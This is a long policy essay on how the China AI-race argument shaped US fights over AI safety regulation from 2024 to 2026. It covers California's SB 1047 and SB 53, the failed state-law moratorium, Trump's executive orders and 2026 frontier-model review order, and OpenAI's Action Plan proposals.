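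Mehta dealt with the security risk of sharing data the same way the sponsors of the antitrust bill did. Only qualified competitors can receive Google's search data, and a company that poses a risk to national security does not qualify. The Justice Department had proposed that condition.

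## State AI safety laws and the attempts to block them, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the argument about China reached the state legislatures. Congress had passed no general AI law, and California, home to most of the leading American developers, was preparing its own. In February, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which Transformer describes as the first American proposal to require safety tests on powerful models before their release.

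### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to secure it against theft, have a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm". Examples of such harm were a weapon causing mass casualties and a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for violations.

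Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm, ran the most visible campaign against the bill. It paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, to warn Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Fortune (2024) reported in July that opponents were giving the same warning. They also complained that the bill was vague, would make developers liable for what customers did with their models, and would hurt start-ups.

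In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models and that this was the worst time to add burdens. The firm disclosed investments in nearly 100 AI companies. But the letter listed seven main objections to the bill, and none of them was about China. The firm argued, for example, that the penalties were excessive, that the thresholds would soon cover start-ups, and that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. The letter also named China as one of the places developers might move to, though a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to choose it.

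The firm exaggerated the bill's requirements when it said developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for hazardous purposes. The bill had only asked for "reasonable assurance", and later for reasonable care, as the journalist Garrison Lovely points out in *Lies and deception*. The firm was right to object that the rules covered companies that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's model, however little they spent. The final version did not treat a company as a developer if it spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

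According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying in California on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Andreessen Horowitz also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, Lovely reports. The Legislature still passed SB 1047 at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

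Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He feared that it would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He worried about curtailing innovation but did not mention China, and he rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI.

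Two weeks earlier he had told a technology conference, "I want to maintain our dominance," referring to California's place in the industry. A veto message gives the reasons a governor wants the public to hear, so it doesn't rule out a private worry about China. But he was under attack for siding with technology companies, and those companies had given him a national security argument. If he had found it convincing, he would have had good reason to mention it.

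A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo outside audits. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled Washington with its R1 model, and fear of Chinese AI was greater than in 2024. SB 53 still became law, which suggests that this fear had not decided the fate of SB 1047, although SB 53's lighter demands also helped it.

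### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, since the bill ran to about a thousand pages and mostly concerned taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

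*The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, collects some of the arguments for the moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country in that race, and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had already argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it rather than by copying European regulation.

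On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect laws on children's safety online and her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it protected neither well enough. The moratorium's supporters then gave up, and Cruz himself voted to remove it, so the final count exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. But the budget bill needed only a simple majority in a Senate with 53 Republicans, and too few of them were willing to keep the moratorium, even though the White House and much of the industry supported the race narrative.

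### The December 2025 executive order

Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. In November, President Trump warned that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard. On 11 December he signed an executive order against state AI laws. Its opening section describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and says American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it.

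The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. It also threatened states on that list with the loss of some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on the courts, on Congress, and on whether the threat deterred states. Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting duties on developers of the largest models.

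Unlike Newsom, Trump cited the AI race with China as a reason for his decision, but he also had other reasons. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results. That complaint has more to do with American arguments over race and sex than with competition with China. Several of his AI advisers also came from the investment firms and companies that wanted preemption. The arms race narrative may have persuaded Trump, or he may have used it as the most presentable argument for something he already wanted.

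### Advertising and election money

The industry also took the argument to voters. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads about the AI race with China, urging people to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and let China surge ahead. Viewers could not have told from the group's name that it was linked to Meta, which had opposed SB 1047 and had an obvious interest in fewer state laws.

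In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC. Such committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

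One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The super PAC's leaders said the act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. They also complained about jobs, growth and the patchwork of state laws. Governor Hochul signed the act anyway, but first made the legislature agree to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. This was a real concession to the complaint about differing state laws, but it didn't address the one about China.

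Both sides of the debate had funding. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic has also urged the government to keep advanced chips from China, so it evidently did not think safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race.

### Preemption in 2026

The most serious attempt at a compromise came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026) would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers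 propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. By early December, Trahan had a revised bill of her own. Transformer reported that month, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that none of the three main proposals for regulating the most capable AI models, including Trahan's, would override stronger state laws.

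The executive order had not settled the matter either. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described Colorado's law as the test case in a continuing court fight. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that create a framework for independent audits of AI systems. Congress had still not overridden any state AI law after a year and a half of warnings about China.

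### Would safety rules cost America the race?

The industry's argument rests on four premises: America has a lead to lose, the rules would slow its developers enough to matter, China would not face a similar delay, and the loss would outweigh the safety gained. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and tests similar premises.

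#### The lead

America led China in AI in 2025, though the size of the lead depends on the measure. It had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. But on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Andreessen Horowitz was right that Chinese companies were catching up, but state safety rules can't have been the cause, because no state had a law like SB 1047 in force at the time. At the end of 2026 the best openly available Chinese models still trail the leading American ones by some months.

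Arbel and Tokson think such a lead is worth having but can't become a lasting victory. Their main objection is that military and economic competition in AI continues after every breakthrough, whereas the space race ended when someone reached the Moon. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so a leader's progress speeds up the follower too. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors now knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has since accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

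Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends on huge factories and on skills that nobody can copy from a paper. Much of America's advantage in computing power depends on the chip-making machines, which American allies own and operate, so state safety laws barely affect the most durable part of its lead.

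Believers in a race to AGI raise a harder objection, that even a short lead could become permanent once AI begins to improve itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect returns to diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow everyone down. Their doubts are reasonable, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the possibility deserves more weight than they give it. Still, anyone who believes this also has more reason to want tests, since they expect systems that people may be unable to control.

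#### What the rules cost

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety laws, tried to estimate the delay they would cause in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require companies to publish safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and report the results. He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do this kind of testing, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed testing would cost a large company $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost.

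People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested an estimate of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for what campaigners might demand next, such as outside audits. If America can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 per cent increase in costs reduces that to about 9.8 times as large (10 divided by 1.02).

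Alexander thinks that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If multiplying computing power by a given factor always gains the same amount of time, a 2 per cent loss is worth log(1.02) / log(10), or about 0.9 per cent, of those one to two years, which is three to six days. If the rules add 10 per cent, five times Alexander's estimate, the loss is still only two weeks to a month.

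The estimate is rough, and its weakest part is that it treats delay as a financial cost. A law that held back every new model for three months of government review would delay developers by three months, however much computing power they had. SB 1047 did not require state permission, but its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, backed by lawsuits, could have made companies more hesitant than Alexander's figure allows for. Smaller developers would also pay proportionally more, since the same $25 million of testing is 2.5 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

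The same figures show why companies might fight a law that would delay America by less than a week. One per cent of a $25 billion training run is $250 million, more than twice the $100 million that Leading the Future had raised by Transformer's count.

Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation often speeds up innovation. Companies in a British programme that let them test financial products under a regulator's supervision later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others. But the regulator chose which companies to admit and counted those that finished their tests successfully, so these may have been better companies to begin with. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. These examples support the modest conclusion that the cost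 of regulation depends on how legislators write it.

#### China's own rules

David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, complained that the Biden administration had hampered American companies without asking whether China would hamper its own. China's binding rules for generative AI had taken effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and Baidu reportedly had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while it completed one. None of the American state laws has caused a comparable delay.

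The Chinese rules became easier to comply with. Before they took effect, Beijing dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and later most of the leading models cleared the process within weeks. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, thinks China regulates AI leniently enough to give its companies a short-term advantage. The rules are largely about censorship, so a Chinese developer may spend months making a model politically safe and very little time checking whether it could help someone build a weapon. The premise that China leaves its developers free is therefore false, but Beijing can loosen its rules whenever it likes, so American legislators can't count on them to slow Chinese developers.

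#### The safety gained

Some safety rules directly protect America's lead over China. SB 1047 would have required defences against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers, often foreign intelligence services. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether a customer planned to train a powerful model. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft. If Chinese spies stole a finished model, America's lead would shrink by far more than a few days. The campaign that warned of a Chinese advantage said little about these provisions.

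Abiri argues more broadly that a race without rules spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone, including terrorists and hostile states. Alexander adds that a small disaster could bring panicked regulation much heavier than any current law, and thinks that halving the chance of one would justify a 1 per cent rise in training costs. It would, but neither author can show how much a law like SB 53 reduces the risk. A company could comply by publishing a weak safety plan. The argument from the race fails against laws of this kind mainly because they cost so little to comply with. It would be much stronger against a law that made developers wait months for a licence.

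Alexander also questions how seriously some opponents take their own argument, since they want to sell advanced chips to China. He thinks those sales would shrink the American lead far more than any safety law would.

### Fifty sets of rules

The industry's argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger than its argument against any single law. A company that offers an AI model nationwide must obey the laws of every state where it does business, and fifty legislatures could require fifty different sets of tests and reports. a16z complained in 2024 that SB 1047 could apply even to developers with no customers in California. Large companies can hire lawyers to handle the different requirements, but a start-up with twenty employees may decide to stay out of some states or not to launch at all.

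For the laws on the largest models, the real cost of complying is probably much nearer to that of one regime than of fifty, because the states have not so far demanded entirely separate work. Once New York had agreed to move its law closer to California's, a developer could reuse much of the same work for both. If every state did demand separate work, at 1 per cent of training costs each, the total would be 50 per cent, and the tenfold advantage would fall to about 6.7. By the same conversion as before, that would mean a loss of two to four months, which is serious if months matter.

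Laws on the use of AI are a bigger problem. Alexander dismisses the complaint about safety laws but makes an exception for the Colorado AI Act of 2024. As he describes it, schools, hospitals and employers that used AI to make decisions would have had to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected, and let them appeal. Thousands of organisations with no expertise in AI would have had to comply, and some might have decided not to use it. He thinks China's best chance is to put AI to use faster than America does, even if its models are somewhat worse. Many such laws, all slightly different, could therefore slow America's adoption of AI, and a lead in computing power would not make up for that. Their cost is also harder to estimate than the cost of testing a model.

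Most of the complaint about the patchwork of state laws does not depend on China. Filling in the same form fifty times would be just as wasteful if China had no AI industry, and companies made the same case for a single national privacy law in 2022. China matters to the complaint that the patchwork slows AI down, especially its adoption by schools, hospitals and factories. But that complaint is no reason to prefer a weak national rule to a strict one, since either would end the patchwork. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal one, and its supporters needed the race narrative to defend that. The June 2026 draft, with one set of federal audits, would have dealt with much of the patchwork without relying on the assumption that safety rules would make the US lose the race.

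## The White House order on reviewing new AI models, May and June 2026

While Congress and the states argued over preemption in the spring of 2026, the White House was drafting an order on federal review of new AI models. The immediate cause was a fear of hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and had given it only to selected companies and banks so that they could fix their systems first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting about the model, as Binkley and O'Brien report in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

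### The draft order

Around the end of April, the National Cyber Director's office met technology companies and trade groups. The office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put speed first to beat China.

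Officials disagreed about how far the order should go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, answered on social media that Trump was not in the business of picking winners and losers, as Kahn recounts in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* cites a CNN report that the order would originally have compelled companies to share their models. By the third week of May, participation was voluntary.

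Journalists obtained that draft, so its contents are fairly well known. Most of it concerned the government's own computer systems, as the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Another part would have let developers ask for a decision from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, on whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", a model whose hacking ability passed a secret threshold. The developer could then have given the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that would use it early to strengthen critical infrastructure. One clause ruled out any mandatory licence.

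News reports usually described the window as 90 days before public release. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) quotes wording under which the 90 days ended when the trusted partners got the model, so public release could have come later.

Three people told Politico that industry officials wanted 14 days instead of 90 (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*). A developer that waited 90 days might have released a model that competitors had already overtaken, since companies had recently released six models within three months, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order. A competitor that declined to take part would not have had to wait.

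### The cancellation on 21 May

On Tuesday 19 May officials described the order to companies, and Vice President JD Vance told reporters that Trump wanted to win the AI race and protect people. The next day the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on Thursday afternoon. It called the ceremony off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes.

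Trump told reporters that he postponed signing the order because he didn't like certain aspects of it. He said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He was also worried about the economy. In the longer quotation in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), he then talked about the jobs AI was creating, and only after that said the order "could have been a blocker".

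Most of what is known about who persuaded Trump comes from anonymous sources. A senior White House official and two other people told Cai and colleagues that David Sacks was responsible. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still advised him informally. He had taken part in a review of the order that week, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began saying he worried that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. The official and one of the other sources said Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, and that reviewing models before release would slow innovation and harm the United States in its race with China.

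Sacks did not answer Politico's request for comment, but he had already said part of this in public. On his podcast earlier in May, he called government approvals before release a solution to "a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an Agence France-Presse report, quotes the remark and adds that he thought the worries about Mythos were legitimate. The reported China argument also closely matches what Trump told reporters that day, which makes the account of the call more believable. But Trump had been warning for months that regulation would let China catch up, so he didn't need Sacks to suggest it.

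The evidence about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. The Washington Post's account, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), relies on three anonymous people who said that calls from both men helped persuade Trump not to sign. Musk replied on X that this was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. Neither denied that a conversation took place, so the dispute is about timing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* puts all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which doesn't settle whether they came before his decision. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also credits both men, but its sources are unnamed too and may include some of the people who spoke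 to the Post.

### The order Trump signed

A week later two senior officials told Politico that the White House had split into three camps over AI. Sacks was in the camp that wanted light regulation so that American companies could compete with China, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). By then others were reviving the order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which also relies on anonymous officials, gives most of the credit to Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Aides worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June Wiles and Bessent met Trump's other advisers, with Sacks joining by phone, and that night Trump approved a revised text. He signed it on 2 June without a ceremony, twelve days after cancelling the first.

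The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences between the draft and the final order. The draft gave the government access to models up to 90 days before their release to trusted partners, and the final order reduced this to up to 30 days. The final order also gave the Secretary of Commerce a formal role in the consultations, where the draft had named only the head of a standards agency within the department. The rest was substantially the same, with participation still voluntary and the NSA still deciding which models the order covered.

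*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the final text published in the Federal Register, does not mention China. In it, Trump refers to unnamed adversaries and to "global AI dominance", and boasts of refusing to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The May draft also included that boast.

Sacks praised the signed order because it "expressly forbids" a licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). A source for Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited him with pushing for that ban and with securing the voluntary framework and the shorter window. The draft he had reportedly stopped was already voluntary and already contained the ban, so if he won those two points, he must have done so before 21 May. The main change after his call was to the window, which was cut by 60 days,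 while the industry had asked for a cut of 76.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as a sign that those who want AI to develop as fast as possible still dominated the administration. Their conclusions differed because the industry gained little compared with the May draft but a great deal compared with a mandatory review.

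### How the review has worked since

The administration began restricting models before the new system was in place. In the second week of June it suddenly banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of its newest Mythos model, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this on 26 June and said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved, according to PYMNTS, citing Politico.

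Both measures went further than the order Trump had cancelled for fear of slowing American companies down. RANE, a political risk advisory firm, warned that the measures could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. That argument is more convincing against these measures than against the May draft, because a foreign customer who loses access to an American model has an immediate reason to try a Chinese one.

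Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement. Smaller developers, who had no part in the arrangement, were unhappy, according to the title of Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was still secret in October, when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

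Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether any company has refused one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI's experience in June makes that plausible, and to that extent Sacks was right to worry that voluntary review wouldn't stay voluntary. But Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without settled rules the government would get access to models through back channels, on terms it set case by case, and the June restrictions look more like that. The secrecy also gives the largest companies an advantage that has nothing to do with China, since they know the rules and their smaller competitors have to guess.

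### Why Trump stopped the order and then signed it

This episode gives more direct evidence that the China argument can change a decision than any of the earlier fights over antitrust, privacy or state laws. The president was about to sign the order but refused, citing the lead over China as a reason, reportedly within hours of hearing that argument from an adviser. Yet he signed a very similar order twelve days later, though the competition with China had changed little.

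The window's length had changed and, by WIRED's account, so had the companies' attitude. Executives at several of the largest told the administration that models were becoming more powerful and that it couldn't put off an order forever. Trump then felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days. If this is accurate, the companies' consent mattered more to him than the state of the race. That supports the critics' general complaint about the industry's influence, but it weakens their more specific claim that this influence comes from the race narrative.

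The companies also wanted different things. OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured the voluntary review before the cancellation, although OpenAI's president had helped found the super PAC that attacked New York's safety law as a gift to China. Both companies were already limiting access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, so a review would have been less of a burden to them than to a company planning an immediate release. Musk and Zuckerberg run competing companies, but Musk's xAI had agreed to government testing only two weeks earlier. If Musk did object, he probably objected to the terms of this order rather than to testing itself.

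A simpler explanation is that Trump "just hates regulation", as one person told Axios, and that China was the most respectable reason he could give. This fits the cancellation but not what followed, since he signed the order anyway and his administration then imposed much heavier restrictions. Four people told Politico that the delay was partly due to chief executives who could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all expected to send someone more junior. This could explain why the ceremony was postponed but not why the window was shortened, and Trump was evidently willing to sign without an audience.

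Rivalry between departments probably made the order easier to stop. Commerce wanted to keep its leading role in testing models while the intelligence agencies were competing for it, and someone in the industry asked Axios why the Treasury should be in charge of finding software flaws. But these disputes were probably not the main obstacle, because the signed order still left the NSA and the Treasury in their leading roles and only slightly improved Commerce's position.

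The claim about China had some merit when the window was 90 days, since three months is a large part of a lead of only some months. But the review would have delayed only a model's release. A company could have kept using the model for its own research and started training the next one, so the delay would have mostly slowed sales and the spread of AI through the economy, and much less any race to AGI. A company that feared losing customers to a Chinese competitor could also have declined to take part.

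Trump's signature would have let Bessent begin exploring talks with Beijing about a similar framework covering both countries, a person familiar with the matter told WIRED. Those talks were on hold until the administration settled its own policy, so the cancellation also delayed an attempt to bring China into a review of advanced models.

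## OpenAI's proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan

In the earlier fights, companies mostly used China as an argument against new rules. Early in 2025 the Trump administration gave them an opportunity to ask for help by inviting suggestions for an AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments by the mid-March deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI's 15 pages of proposals (2025) began with a line about American dominance from Trump's January executive order, then warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

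Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and says that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal. OpenAI does invoke China under each of its five headings (state laws, exports, copyright, infrastructure and government purchasing). But it makes many of the individual requests under them, such as tax-favoured savings plans for training electricians, without an argument about China.

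### State laws and copyright

OpenAI first asked the federal government to preempt state rules on the safety of the most capable models, such as SB 1047. Companies would be protected from these rules if they voluntarily shared information about their models with the federal government and let it test them. OpenAI argued that such rules help China because a state can enforce them more easily against an American company than a Chinese one. This argument is stronger than the claim that China does not regulate its developers, since California's attorney general would have trouble enforcing state law against a laboratory in Hangzhou. It applies best to free Chinese models that anyone can download, because a Chinese company with paying customers in California would have more to lose by ignoring the state's laws. OpenAI also cited 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year, though most bills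 never become law.

OpenAI got half of the exchange it had proposed. The plan, published on 23 July, put the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute in charge of working with developers to test their models for national security risks, much as OpenAI had suggested. But the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state laws three weeks earlier. The plan only recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funding, and it promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones. Trump's December order went further, but OpenAI had noted in a footnote that preemption requires an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one.

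In the copyright section, OpenAI wanted the government to defend the view that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, the exception in American law that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. In its most dramatic claim about China, OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers would use the data anyway, and that if American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI at the time for training on their work, so a favourable policy could have saved it a great deal in damages and licence fees.

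Without fair use, American companies would have to pay for much of the data, but they would not necessarily lose access to it. OpenAI already had licensing agreements with several publishers. Its argument is incomplete because the effect on the race depends on how much licences would cost compared with chips and electricity, and OpenAI gave no figure. Negotiating with millions of authors might well be impractical, but that would be true regardless of competition with China.

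The administration left copyright out of the plan, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a policy database's copy of the recommendations, has no section on it. Trump sided with the companies in his speech presenting the plan (covered in *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy*), but the speech doesn't bind the courts. In June 2025 a federal court had ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

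### Data centres and electricity

OpenAI's longest list of requests concerned infrastructure. It wanted loans, tax credits and guarantees for data centres, and a government commitment to buy computing power. It also wanted a law to speed up the building of power lines and gas pipelines, exemptions from environmental review, and priority for data centres in the supply of turbines and transformers. It warned that otherwise hundreds of billions of dollars would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP". OpenAI would have gained a lot from cheaper loans and faster permits, because in January it had announced Stargate, a private venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres.

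The warning about money going to China has not held up well. In *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) puts five large American companies' investment in AI and data centres at about $342 billion in 2025 and finds no shortage of private capital.

OpenAI had a better case on electricity. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, pointed to China's rapid progress on new energy in an interview for Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. Chen, who opposes most of what OpenAI wanted, agrees that the United States doesn't produce enough power for the demand the industry predicts. The administration exaggerated the contrast when it wrote in the plan that American energy capacity had "stagnated since the 1970s". U.S. generating capacity has roughly doubled since 1980, but electricity use stayed almost flat for most of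 the two decades before the AI boom, while China's grew enormously.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted on data centres. CSET lists three executive orders that Trump signed with the plan, including one on data centres. In that order, he directed agencies to offer federal land for these projects and to exempt them from full environmental review where possible, which also gives local people fewer chances to object. He also told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments for qualifying projects.

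That is very close to OpenAI's list, but OpenAI can't take much credit for the financial proposals or the leasing of federal land. It had presented its financial requests as support for "solutions already proposed by this Administration", and President Biden had ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres in January 2025, two months before OpenAI submitted its proposals.

In a letter of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's recognition of how critical AI was to the national interest. Chen reports that the company also asked the administration to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. When Chen wrote in January 2026, the White House had not yet given details of the financial help it would offer.

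In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Altman then said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, although the company had supported guarantees, among other measures, in March.

### Government purchasing and exports

OpenAI complained that security approval for selling AI services to federal agencies took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial market. It proposed a faster route, and one of its suggested criteria was that a company's own model rank in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI would have met this criterion easily, but a small company selling a specialised tool built on someone else's model would not. OpenAI supported the proposal by arguing that Beijing had ambitious targets for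 using AI in its administration, security services and military. This argument was reasonable as a claim about AI adoption.

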